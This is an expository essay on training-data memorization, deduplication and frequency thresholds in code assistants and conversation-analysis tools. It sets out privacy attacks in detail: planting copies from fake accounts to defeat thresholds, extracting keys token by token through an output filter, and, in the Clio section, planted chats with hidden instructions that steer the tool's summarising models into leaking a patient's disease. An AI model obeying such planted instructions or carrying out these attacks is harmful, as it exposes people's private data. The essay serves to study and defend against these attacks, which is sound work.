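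A high count doesn't show permission either. Code without a licence is under full copyright by default, yet people copy it constantly. In *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) traced copied files between open-source projects and found a potential licence breach in 39.4% of the project combinations. Only 2.43% of the copying was visible in projects' declared dependencies, so the usual licence-checking tools would miss nearly all of it. In *What the Fork?*, Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2022) described packages in the main JavaScript library collection that duplicate another package without mentioning it.

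The same problem affects training data. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 36.9% of the files in The Stack v2 with a wrongly recorded origin had a different licence status at the earlier origin. Some of these differences were harmless, such as a permissive licence where the dataset had recorded none, but about one in eight involved a restrictive licence. Copyright and privacy are separate matters, but in both cases many people may have copied something that the first of them had no right to share.

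### Widely shared and still private

Brown and colleagues argue that even a perfect count of independent sources wouldn't settle whether a text is private, because privacy depends on the context in which somebody shared it. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes a disclosure by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. For example, a crisis counsellor may tell the emergency services what a suicidal caller said, but may not tell the caller's employer.

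On this view, the number of people who already know something doesn't decide whether one more person may learn it. Around 300 journalists exchanged messages for a year about the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore shell companies, before publishing anything. A model trained on their email could have revealed the investigation or the names of its sources. Brown and colleagues conclude from cases like this that there is no number k at which information shared by k users can reasonably be assumed harmless. The journalists later made their findings public but had to keep their sources' identities secret, even though both could have appeared equally often in the same emails.

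Counting can still be defended, because most text with a very high count is common knowledge, such as licences, import statements, proverbs and phrases like "very much", and nobody is harmed if an assistant repeats it. Brown and colleagues recommend training language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use, but they concede that such text remains difficult to separate from the rest. A company that has to release a product may reasonably prefer an imperfect count to a standard it can't apply.

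The reply holds for most repeated text, and more strongly when the company counts independent sources. A line that ten unrelated firms wrote separately is much more likely to be common knowledge than a line found in 41 forks. But a privacy rule also has to work for the exceptions. If one in 1,000 patterns above the threshold is a working database password, the customer who owns that database is exposed even if the other 999 patterns are harmless.

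The General Public License is safe to repeat because the person receiving it could have looked it up. The holders of 23 accounts have access to the password, but a stranger using the code assistant does not. The company could test for this by checking whether a pattern also appears in material that its author published for general use. An import statement would pass, but a password found only in private repositories would fail, however many forks there were. Searching the open web would be a poor substitute because it would also find the home address that twelve accounts posted to intimidate someone.

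## Counting near-duplicates and what the model learned from them

Copying a secret raises its count and also gives the model more copies to train on, and repetition is a large part of what makes a model memorize a text. In experiments from 2022 with web-scraped training data, a sequence that occurred ten times in the data appeared in language models' output about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence that occurred once. If the rate kept rising with the cube of the count like this, the model would produce the password from 41 repositories about 69,000 times as often as a password from a single file.

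That figure is only a rough guide. Text with many copies is often boilerplate, which is easy to predict anyway, so part of the thousandfold difference may come from the kind of text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues, in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed documents that already contained the longer texts, to keep the counts accurate. Memorization still rose steeply with the number of copies. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, the larger model supplied a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography.

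### Why the threshold and deduplication pull in opposite directions

With N = 10, the rule lets the code assistant output text that has at least ten copies, which is the text its model is most likely to have memorized. It blocks text with one copy, which the model would rarely have produced anyway. Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text from training data, instead acts on text with many copies. It would cut the 41 copies of the password to one so that the model is less likely to learn it.

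Frequency thresholds are based on a high count being evidence that a text is public, and deduplication is based on repetition causing memorization. Both are reasonable, and both hold for the General Public License, where memorization harms nobody. When other people have copied a private text, the high count wrongly suggests that the text is public, but the copies still cause memorization.

A company can use both rules if it counts in the original data and trains on the deduplicated data. If it deduplicated first, almost everything would have a count of 1 and the threshold would block it. But when the company counts in the original data, the password has a stored count of 41, so an output filter that relies on that count would still release it. Deduplication makes the model less likely to produce the password, but the threshold adds no protection.

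### How to find repeated and nearly repeated text

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) uses one method for exact repeats and another for similar documents. The first relies on a suffix array, a list of text positions sorted by the text that starts at each one, which is also used to count n-grams. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" begin with the same three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word. A program can find every repeat in a dataset by going through the list once and comparing each entry with the next. Lee and colleagues recorded a duplicate wherever two neighbours shared at least their first 50 tokens, and removed the shared passage from one of the two documents.

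This method misses repeats shorter than 50 tokens, and longer ones if someone has changed a token every few lines. It would find the password in an unedited fork, where the lines around it are identical too, but not in two otherwise different files.

MinHash, the second method, compares whole documents. A program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens. The similarity of documents $A$ and $B$ is the share of all their distinct runs that occur in both, which is known as the Jaccard index:

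$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing the full sets for every pair of documents would take far too long. The program instead uses a hash function to turn each run into an effectively random number, and keeps only the lowest number for each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The two minimums agree if that run is in both documents, which has probability $J$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature, and the share of matching entries in two signatures estimates the documents' similarity.

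Even the signatures are too many to compare pair by pair. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, describe the usual shortcut, which is to cut each signature into bands and compare only those documents that agree on an entire band. With $r$ bands of $b$ numbers each, a pair with similarity $s$ becomes a candidate with probability

$$1 - (1 - s^b)^r$$

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 then has a 99.5% chance of becoming a candidate, compared with 30% at 0.7 and about 0.04% at 0.5.

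They checked the candidates by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. They accepted a pair as near-duplicates if

$$1 - \frac{\text{EditDistance}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)} > 0.8$$

and joined linked pairs into clusters. A cluster can therefore contain two documents that are not very similar to each other, if a third resembles both.

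MinHash misses a passage that two otherwise different documents share. It also handles scattered edits poorly, because one changed token changes up to five runs. Replacing ten random tokens in a 100-token text leaves, on average, about 56 of its 96 five-token runs intact, for a similarity of about 0.41. At the settings above, a pair with that similarity has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a candidate for the edit distance check, which would easily accept it because 90% of the tokens still match.

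Using edit distance from the start would solve this, but it is far too slow for every pair in a large dataset. It also treats a moved paragraph as many separate edits and misses paraphrases. Comparing all MinHash signatures is faster, but it still took Bore and colleagues five days for 3 million web documents. A standard pipeline with bands took two hours and found 92% of the same near-duplicates.

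The choice of method matters for user data as well as web pages. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching identified 5.81% of 13,197 real chatbot prompts as duplicates, while MinHash identified 31.32%.

### What deduplication gained

Lee and colleagues tested deduplication on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared more than 60,000 times. MinHash marked about 3% of the documents as near-duplicates, and about 7% of the tokens belonged to exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the figures were about 14% and 19%, partly because many sites publish the same article with slightly different formatting.

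The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and deduplicated versions of C4, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. When a model had trained for one pass on the original data, 1.9% of its tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from training text. The share was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the model trained without exact repeats. Both predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original data, and sometimes better.

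A tenfold reduction with almost no downside is a very good result, and a company should deduplicate whatever else it does. But the test looked only for exact copies of 50 tokens, so a copy with a changed name in every sentence didn't count. Models trained on the deduplicated data still completed passages that had duplicates in the original data more often than passages that had always been unique, and Lee and colleagues suggested that stricter deduplication might be necessary. They warned that deduplication isn't enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they said should never be in training data.

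### A memory assembled from near-copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-copy adds to memorization. They used canaries, artificial texts that researchers plant in training data to measure leakage. For each run, they generated 200 canaries of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide whether to include each one. They inserted each included canary into a collection of public-domain books as one exact copy and nine altered versions. They then trained four existing models on the books for one pass: GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

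Next they ran a membership inference attack, which scores each canary from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. They summarised the attack's success as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen canary from the training data gets a more suspicious score than one that was left out. A guess would score 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. They repeated the training with one to ten exact copies of each canary to obtain a scale, and read off the number of exact copies, $\nu_{\text{eq}}$, that gave the same AUC as the altered versions. One of the ten texts was always exact, so the value of each altered version is

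$$\rho = \frac{\nu_{\text{eq}} - 1}{10 - 1}$$

Shilov and colleagues call $\rho$ the exact-duplicate equivalent. A version with $\rho = 1$ adds as much as an exact copy, and one with $\rho = 0$ adds nothing. In one run with ten tokens replaced, the ten texts had the effect of 6.36 exact copies. The first text counts as one copy, so the other nine added 5.36, which makes $\rho$ 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60.

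With 10% of the tokens replaced, $\rho$ ranged from 0.60 for Gemma-2B to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. With half replaced, it was still between 0.13 and 0.19. The researchers tried other changes only on GPT-Neo.

| Change to the 100-token canary | ρ for GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
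| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Pieces shuffled so that 10% of token pairs change order | about 0.53 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording contributes more to memorization than shared meaning does. A passage with ten random token replacements reads like nonsense, but it still adds more than a fluent paraphrase. The paraphrases that added most also kept the most four-token runs from the original. Shilov and colleagues concluded that this memorization depends mainly on overlapping tokens, though they cautioned that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

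Models seem to learn private facts from near-duplicates more easily than they learn exact wording. Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that another model had paraphrased, so that a person's details appeared in many different sentences. When prompted with only the person's name, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these paraphrases revealed the details more often than one trained on exact copies, at least when the number of copies was high. A rule that counts exact wording could find only one copy of each sentence in such data, even though the model had many chances to learn a person's birthday from it.

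Most of the mosaic results concern membership inference, where the attacker already has the text. To test extraction, the researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first half of each canary and scored how closely its continuation matched the second half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.062 after one exact copy, 0.108 after one exact copy and nine versions with ten tokens replaced, and 0.175 after ten exact copies. The nine near-copies therefore raised the average only about 40% as much as nine more exact copies did, though scores varied widely from canary to canary.

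Near-copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose creators had removed similar documents. They picked 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the dataset for variants. From this sample, they estimated that each sequence had on average another 3,000 near-copies in the whole dataset at an edit distance of 10 (about 10% of its tokens) and more than 20,000 at a distance of 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles that use the same template to describe French communes. If the dataset's creators had also removed exact 50-token repeats, about 2,500 near-copies per sequence would have remained at a distance of 20.

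These numbers describe text that was already very common. The researchers didn't expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-copies, so the SlimPajama results don't show how often a secret has them. But some private text exists in many versions. A firm's contracts differ in the client's name and the price, and a configuration file changes a little in each fork.

### Thirteen versions of one notice

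Suppose a customer's repository contains a confidential notice of 100 tokens and twelve versions of it, each with ten tokens changed. At $\rho = 0.65$, the model learns the original roughly as well as if it had trained on

$$1 + 12 \times 0.65 = 8.8$$

exact copies. An exact counter gives the original a count of 1. The calculation stretches the experiment slightly, since Shilov and colleagues tested nine variants and not twelve, but the gap between 1 and 8.8 is too large for that to matter.

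If the changes fall at random, a training data filter that removes exact repeats of 50 tokens would almost never find anything to remove here. A frequency threshold that counts whole passages would delete all thirteen versions, because each occurs once. That protects the notice, but only because the pattern being counted is long. A ten-token piece of the original survives in about a third of the altered versions, so its average count is about 5. With forty altered versions, the average would be about 14, and most pieces would pass a threshold of N = 10 even though one firm wrote them all. Even if those pieces were scattered through the data, they would help the model learn the whole notice.

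To apply a frequency threshold, the company should use near-duplicate search to find which texts derive from one another, then count the independent sources in each family. The thirteen versions of the notice have one author, so their count is 1. Counting the near-duplicates together would be a mistake, because the notice would then have a count of 13 and pass the threshold. That method works well for deduplication, where the company can keep one version and delete the other twelve.

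As with programmers' identities, a missed match is more dangerous than a wrong one, so the 8% that the standard pipeline missed in the test by Bore and colleagues could matter a lot. Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more of them. The company also has to repeat the search whenever customers upload new code. Bore and colleagues built their system for data that keeps growing, and with 30 million documents it found 94% to 97% of what the standard pipeline found, up to eight times as fast.

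The model can also blend the thirteen versions into a fourteenth that appears nowhere in the data, which makes output filtering harder. Cooper and colleagues argue that near-duplicates of a training sequence are in effect part of the training data, and they define membership to include them. An output filter should likewise look for close matches to the generated text, find the family they belong to, and apply the threshold to the number of independent sources in that family. An exact match is enough for the password itself, but the filter still has to count authors. Small edits elsewhere in the forked files would probably do little to stop the model from learning the password.

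### Text that appears only once

If deduplication worked perfectly, the password would appear in the training data once. Researchers disagree about whether a model can memorize a text from a single appearance.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, found that a model can memorize a sequence that occurs only once in its training data. They studied Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two open models whose developers published the training data in order and saved many intermediate versions. They selected sequences that occurred once and didn't compress well, which excluded lists and repeated phrases. They gave each saved version the first 32 tokens of a sequence and measured the edit distance between the 64 tokens it produced next and the original 64. The models had not memorized the great majority of the sequences, but some stayed memorized for the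 rest of the period studied.

Other sequences seemed absent at one point but came back later without further training on them. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. They could recover such sequences early by adding a little random noise to the model's parameters in 200 separate tries and keeping the best result. The same procedure failed for sequences the model had not yet trained on, so the noise wasn't producing the text by luck. A company that tests only the finished model with ordinary prompts could miss these sequences, although the model gives them noticeably higher probability than other text.

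In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argued that memorization from a single appearance is probably an illusion. They examined sequences that Pythia-6.9B could reproduce and sorted the rarest 6% by hand. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts the prompt usually supplied, 21% differed from other texts only in spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% followed a pattern such as a series of numbers, and 8% combined common phrases by a rule that was clear from the prompt. In each case, either the count had missed near-copies or the model could already write the sequence before training on it.

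They also tested the claim by putting a new sequence into a single training batch and continuing to train for 200 steps. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row, on average. When the researchers shuffled the sequence's tokens first, it reproduced about five. Larger batches made the model memorize less, and Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024 examples.

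Duan and colleagues' printed examples fit this explanation fairly well. One is an automated notice that sends Spanish speakers to another chat channel, and another is a website's disclaimer. Both kinds of text exist in many versions. Later versions of the model added an instruction to the chat notice, to type a command that isn't in the original, so the model had probably learned it from another version of the notice. Duan and colleagues counted a text as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 tokens in a row with the original, so they would miss copies of a template with frequent changes.

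The random insertions by Wei and colleagues give the cleanest evidence. For passages from little-read books in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.54 after one copy, 0.56 after four, 0.73 after sixteen and 0.996 after 64. The attack could therefore barely detect a single copy. Yet in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised the scores on some of the inserted test questions. A weak trace of a text can help a model choose between a few given answers even when the model can't recite a page of it.

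Huang and colleagues seem to be right about most text that appears once in a very large dataset, but that isn't enough to promise a customer that nobody will ever extract their password. Like GPT-2's average error, an AUC near 0.5 can hide a few memorized texts. Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorize from fewer copies. The developer may also train on the dataset several times, which repeats even a text with a count of 1.

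Memorization also depends on the size of the dataset and on when the text appears in training. In the Hubble experiments, the same number of copies led to less memorization in a dataset of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. A company that trains a separate model on one customer's code has a far smaller dataset, so a secret in it is much less diluted. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable memory by the end, while text from the last quarter was easier to extract. Wei and colleagues didn't report adding noise to the parameters, so some of the early text may have been latent in the sense that Duan and colleagues describe. No single value of N can mark where memorization begins under all these conditions.

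In the same experiments, each invented biography ended with a random 32-character identifier, similar to a password. When the identifier had enough copies, the models could reproduce it from the biography that preceded it, but the researchers couldn't extract it with the person's name alone. Someone who knows the lines before a password in a configuration file may therefore be able to extract it, even if someone who knows only the firm's name can't.

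### Whether accuracy requires memorizing rare examples

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that training a model to ignore anything that appears only once would make some models less accurate. Real data has a long tail, meaning many unusual cases that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the whole. Many of them will appear in the training data once. One example isn't enough for a learning method to distinguish a mistake from the only specimen of a rare kind that will come up again. If the method ignores both, it will get the rare kind wrong later, so the most accurate method may have to memorize both.

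For the code assistant, the rare case could be a small library that only one customer's code uses. If the model learns nothing from that customer's file, it can't help the next programmer who uses the library. The password in the file is just as rare, and the training objective doesn't distinguish rare text that is useful from rare text that is private.

Huang and colleagues doubt that Feldman's argument explains what language models reproduce. The evidence for it came from image classifiers that memorized the labels of unusual pictures, whereas the texts that language models repeat word for word are mostly neither rare nor mislabelled. Learning to call a function in a rare library also doesn't require reproducing the file. The argument therefore does little to justify leaking a password, but it is a good reason to expect a model to perform worse if it ignores rare data. Deduplication largely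 avoids this problem because it keeps one copy of everything, but a frequency threshold that filters the training data deletes the rare library along with the password. It would also keep both if enough people had forked the repository.

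## Testing the rule against someone who can add data or compare releases

Even a company that counts independent sources correctly assumes that nobody supplied data to change the counts, and that anyone reading the output sees only one release and knows nothing else about the people whose data was used. Computer scientists learned in the 1970s that a minimum group size protects people poorly when either assumption is false.

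Their results matter here because a frequency threshold is a form of k-anonymity applied to patterns, with N in place of k and sources in place of records. It is weaker in one respect, because it checks one pattern at a time without accounting for what the reader already knows, whereas anyone applying k-anonymity has to list what an outsider might know.

### How a minimum group size fails

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) studies databases that answer questions about groups of people but refuse questions about groups that are too small. Its example is an invented college with 12 employees, five of them women, where the smallest permitted group is 2. The database also refuses groups of more than 10, because someone could subtract the answer from the total for all 12 to learn about anyone left out.

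| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

Suppose someone knows that Cook is a female mathematics professor and wants to know her salary. The database will report that there are two female mathematics professors, and that two of them earn $25,000. Both answers meet the minimum, but together they reveal Cook's salary because everyone in her group has the same one. Frequency thresholds share this weakness, which l-diversity tries to fix. If ten banks' repositories contain the same workaround for a flaw in a supplier's payment software, the workaround meets a threshold of N = 10. But if those banks are the supplier's only customers, anyone with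 the customer list learns that all ten have the flaw.

Outside knowledge can also reveal one person's data. The two women in computer science earn a total of $18,000, which the database will release. Irons knows that she earns $3,000, so she can work out that Dodd earns $15,000. Denning and Schlorer noted in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) that a group of two may need protection for this reason. A larger minimum makes the calculation harder but doesn't prevent it, since someone who knows nine of ten salaries can still get the tenth from the total. Few people know the private details of nine strangers, but anyone who supplied nine of the ten records already knows what those records contain.

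Comparing two releases can reveal Dodd's salary to someone who knows none of the others. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four women who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000. Both groups are large enough, and the difference is Dodd's $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the second group a tracker. They also found a general tracker, a single group $T$ that works against everybody in the database. If $q$ is the total for a group and $C$ is the group that the database refuses to report on, then

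$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(\text{everyone})$$

The two groups on the right count the members of $C$ twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the overall total leaves $C$. With the seven men as $T$, the men and Dodd earn $119,000 and the women earn $90,000. The attacker adds the men's and women's totals to get $194,000 for everyone, and $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 again gives $15,000. Any group can serve as $T$ if it has at least $2k$ members and leaves out at least $2k$ people. Raising $k$ therefore doesn't prevent the attack until $k$ exceeds a quarter of the database, and a version with two trackers can work until $k$ exceeds a third. By then the rule blocks so many questions that the database is of little use.

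The code assistant's users can make a similar comparison over time. Suppose ten firms' code contains a certain line and the assistant completes it. One firm cancels its contract, so the company deletes that firm's repositories and updates its counts, and the assistant stops completing the line. Both versions of the assistant complied with N = 10, but if nothing else changed, anyone who noticed the cancellation and the missing completion can tell that the departing firm had the line.

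Two releases that are each safe can also be unsafe together. Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, EdX, after making the data 5-anonymous for 17 sets of attributes separately. Sixteen of the sets combined a student's gender, year of birth and country with enrolment and the number of forum posts in one course. The other was the list of courses the student had joined. Suppose five women of the same age and country each wrote three posts in one course, and five wrote two posts in another. If only one woman belongs to both groups, anyone who knows both of her post counts can find her record.

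Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, found that 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique when all the sets were combined. Some of them might still match several people, because many students hadn't given their gender or year of birth. After allowing for this, 9,125 were still unique. Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's access to a search tool on LinkedIn, looked for 135 students who had earned course certificates, and found three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. The records showed that each of them had also failed to complete a course. Three out of 135 is a low rate, but specialists had prepared this dataset to comply with a US privacy law, and an employer could have run the same search.

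The EdX data also failed one of its own 17 tests, because 245 students each had a list of courses that no other student in the data shared. Cohen suspects that the publishers tested the course lists first and then deleted some records to pass the other tests, which left a few groups too small. A company that deletes a customer's data has to count again, because the deletion can also leave a group too small.

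Combining permitted outputs is the failure that affects a code assistant most, because a programmer can ask for thousands of completions. Ten firms may use a certain logging library, ten an unusual date format, and ten a particular supplier's interface. If only one firm uses all three, a few permitted completions in one session can show whose code the assistant is drawing on. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when the phone number passes the threshold in three common pieces.

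### Planting the missing copies

Denning and colleagues described another trick for groups that are too small to ask about. The attacker adds unrelated people to the group until it reaches the minimum, then subtracts them from the answer. They called this padding a mask. In their setting, the attacker could only pad with records already in the database, but someone who can upload repositories or open accounts can create new records for the padding.

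Suppose $t$ sources other than the attacker have a certain pattern, and the attacker adds it from $N - 1$ accounts. The rule releases the pattern if

$$t + (N - 1) \ge N, \quad \text{that is, if } t \ge 1$$

The attacker has effectively lowered the threshold from ten to one, so if only the target could have the pattern, its appearance proves that the target has it.

An attacker who can add data can defeat even the strict rule that a pattern needs ten original authors at ten different companies. Under that rule, the database password has a count of 1, so the assistant blocks it. An attacker with a list of 1,000 likely passwords registers nine accounts in the names of nine companies and uses each account to post the whole list in a different project. After the next count update, 999 of the passwords have a count of 9 and the real one has a count of 10. The attacker asks the assistant to repeat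 each password, and the filter lets only the real one through.

The attacker needs to know N, but can find it by planting one made-up word from one account, another from two accounts, and so on, then seeing which words the assistant will output. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that an attacker can learn the similarity threshold used for deduplication by planting dummy near-duplicates, if the developer keeps the same settings from one training run to the next.

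If the company raises N from 10 to 20, the attacker needs only ten more accounts. Detecting copies doesn't help much either, because the nine projects need to share only a list of short strings, which the attacker can reorder in each. The company would do better to make each source expensive to fake, for example by counting only firms that have signed a contract and paid for some months. This would stop a casual attacker, but not nine real customers who cooperate or someone who controls nine companies.

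An attacker who plants copies of a string can only confirm a guess. A long random password won't be on any list of guesses, so the attacker needs a way to find it piece by piece, and some output filters provide one.

### What a blocked output reveals

Hiding data can reveal something about it if the reader knows why it was hidden. Cohen gives the example of a small table that records whether each person is old and whether they are rich. A program makes the table 2-anonymous, hiding no more than necessary. Two people's published rows match, showing that neither is rich but hiding whether they are old. If both were old, or neither was, their rows would have matched without hiding anything, so exactly one of them is old. Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, every k-anonymity method that replaces values with broader categories only as far as necessary is open to attacks like this, even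 if it treats every attribute as something an outsider might know.

An output filter can reveal information in the same way, because a user who sees it block a text learns something about the count. How much the user learns depends on the rule.

| Rule with N = 10 | Nobody has the pattern | One customer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Release only patterns with a count of 10 or more | Blocked | Blocked |
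| The same rule after nine planted copies | Blocked | Released |
| Block only patterns with a count of 1 to 9 | Released | Blocked |

The strict rule in the first row gives the same result in both cases, so an attacker can't tell from a single block whether a customer has the pattern. Under the looser rule in the last row, the attacker can tell immediately, without planting anything.

Debenedetti and colleagues studied filters that block any long match with the training data, which leak in the same way as the looser rule. If such a system outputs a long sequence word for word, that sequence can't have been in the data. Showing that a sequence was in the data is harder, because the model may have written something else even without the filter. To address this, the researchers repeated the whole sequence several times in the prompt and stopped just before the end of the last repetition. Any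 capable model will continue the repetition, so if it doesn't, the filter has almost certainly intervened. If users can switch the filter off, they can also compare the outputs with and without it.

They tried this on GitHub Copilot using code from different dates in the history of tqdm, a popular Python library. With its filter on, Copilot would output the code from every change made after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected its data around then. Some results for earlier changes were wrong, apparently because the filter also catches near matches. The test used public code and harmed nobody, but the same method would show whether a filter's index contained a firm's private code.

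The researchers then used a filter to extract secrets that the model had never learned. For GPT-Neo models, they built a Bloom filter of every 20-token sequence in the training data, then added 1,000 private keys of 512 characters each to the filter but not to the training data. The attack starts from the standard line that opens every such key file and tests the possible next tokens. When the filter blocks one, the attacker adds it to the known text and moves on to the next. This recovered about 90% of the keys with around 340,000 queries each, and model size made almost no difference. The filter confirms each token separately, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the key's length, whereas guessing a whole key at once would be impossible. At the same rate, a 16-character password would take about 10,000 queries.

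A company should limit the number of queries, but 10,000 completions isn't many for a code assistant. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that training the model with differential privacy doesn't prevent this attack, because the filter uses the training data directly.

The strict rule protects much better against this attacker. It blocks both the right next character and the wrong ones, so the attacker learns nothing by querying alone. An attacker who knows the line before the password could plant every possible next character from nine accounts, but would have to wait for the company to update its counts before learning which one is right. If the company updates them every few months, as GitHub does with Copilot's index, extracting a 16-character password would take years. A company that uses a threshold as an output filter should therefore accept the extra blocking and keep the strict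 rule.

Deduplication can leak in a similar way, since whether one text stays in the data depends on whether another is there. In an experiment with an image classifier, Debenedetti and colleagues planted a wrongly labelled copy of a target image. If the target was in the data, deduplication deleted both, and the model showed no sign of learning the wrong label. The attack identified 98% of the targets that were present, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Without deduplication, an earlier attack that also planted one copy identified 4%. Keeping one copy of each duplicate reduced the new attack's detection rate to 41%, but if the filter also removed near-duplicates, eight specially designed near-copies raised it to 90%. The researchers still recommend deduplication, because repeated text leaks much more without it.

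### Forty-nine planted chats

In March 2026, Annamalai and colleagues ran a planted-copies attack on their own copy of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations. They set the minimum cluster size to 50 and planted 49 chats. The target was an invented patient who had discussed their symptoms and diagnosis with a chatbot. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

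The planted chats resembled the target's so that Clio would group them together. They also contained hidden instructions for the models inside Clio. Some instructions were meant to get the planted text through the first summary unchanged, and others to make the model that describes each cluster include the patient's medical history. If the target's chat joined the planted ones, the cluster had 50 members and Clio published a description of it. Otherwise, the cluster had 49 members and Clio discarded it.

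The researchers repeated this for 100 patients, mixing each patient's chat with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. When no useful description appeared, the attacker guessed the disease from the known details, and the success rates below include these guesses. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Target joined the planted chats | Disease identified |
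|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 39% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% |
| Qwen | 89% | 81% |

An attacker who answered only when a description revealed a disease was right every time. Because the attacker knows which answers to trust, the attack is more serious than it appears from the average of 39%.

The attack became much weaker as the dataset grew. In a further test, the attacker knew five symptoms, so guessing without the attack would be right 50% of the time. With the Claude models, the attack succeeded for 63% of patients among 1,000 chats, 54% among 10,000 and 52% among 100,000. In the largest dataset, the planted chats rarely ended up with the target, though the attack still extracted the disease from two chats. Anthropic's recent studies for outside researchers used about 250,000 conversations each, so an attack of this strength would probably fail against almost everyone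 in them.

Clio's other layers didn't make up for the threshold. The models that write the first summaries had instructions to leave out personal details, but many summaries still included a patient's age, gender or disease. Annamalai and colleagues tested the final check separately on 205 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. The model that performs the check flagged none of them and gave its top privacy score to more than half, often because they contained no names or places. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's cluster descriptions, but they also relied on a model's judgement, and nobody had planted chats in their data. Their result is therefore decent evidence about ordinary use but little evidence about attacks.

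The real system is probably harder to attack than the researchers' copy. The copy applied its minimum to the number of chats, whereas Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so an attacker would have to spread the chats over many fake ones. An outsider also needs to see the cluster descriptions, which Anthropic doesn't publish in full, though Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an outsider could work with a curious employee. Clio's creators acknowledged the general risk and said they were looking at better filtering and restricted access. Anthropic has since decided to raise its minimums, so an attacker would need proportionally more chats and accounts.

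Random sampling probably helps more than a higher minimum. If the company analyses one conversation in 100, the target's chat has a 1% chance of being in the sample. An attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the number sampled would typically vary by about seven either way. The cluster's appearance would then prove nothing about the target, because the planted chats might have reached 50 on their own. The attacker would have to learn the disease from the description. Annamalai and colleagues expected sampling to lower the average success rate but not to protect a target whose chat is sampled.

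They also tried a version of the system with differential privacy at two settings, and it resisted the attack much better at one of them.

### A test with passive canaries

Two months before the attack on Clio, *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) reported that a minimum cluster size and simple redaction together reduced leakage to zero. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted canaries in 60% of them. The canaries included invented email addresses, phone numbers and short unique phrases. A program clustered the conversations by topic and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it, a deliberately risky method. Without protection, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries leaked at least one.

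Mehta then discarded clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. The program published 32 clusters instead of 54, and none of them leaked a canary.

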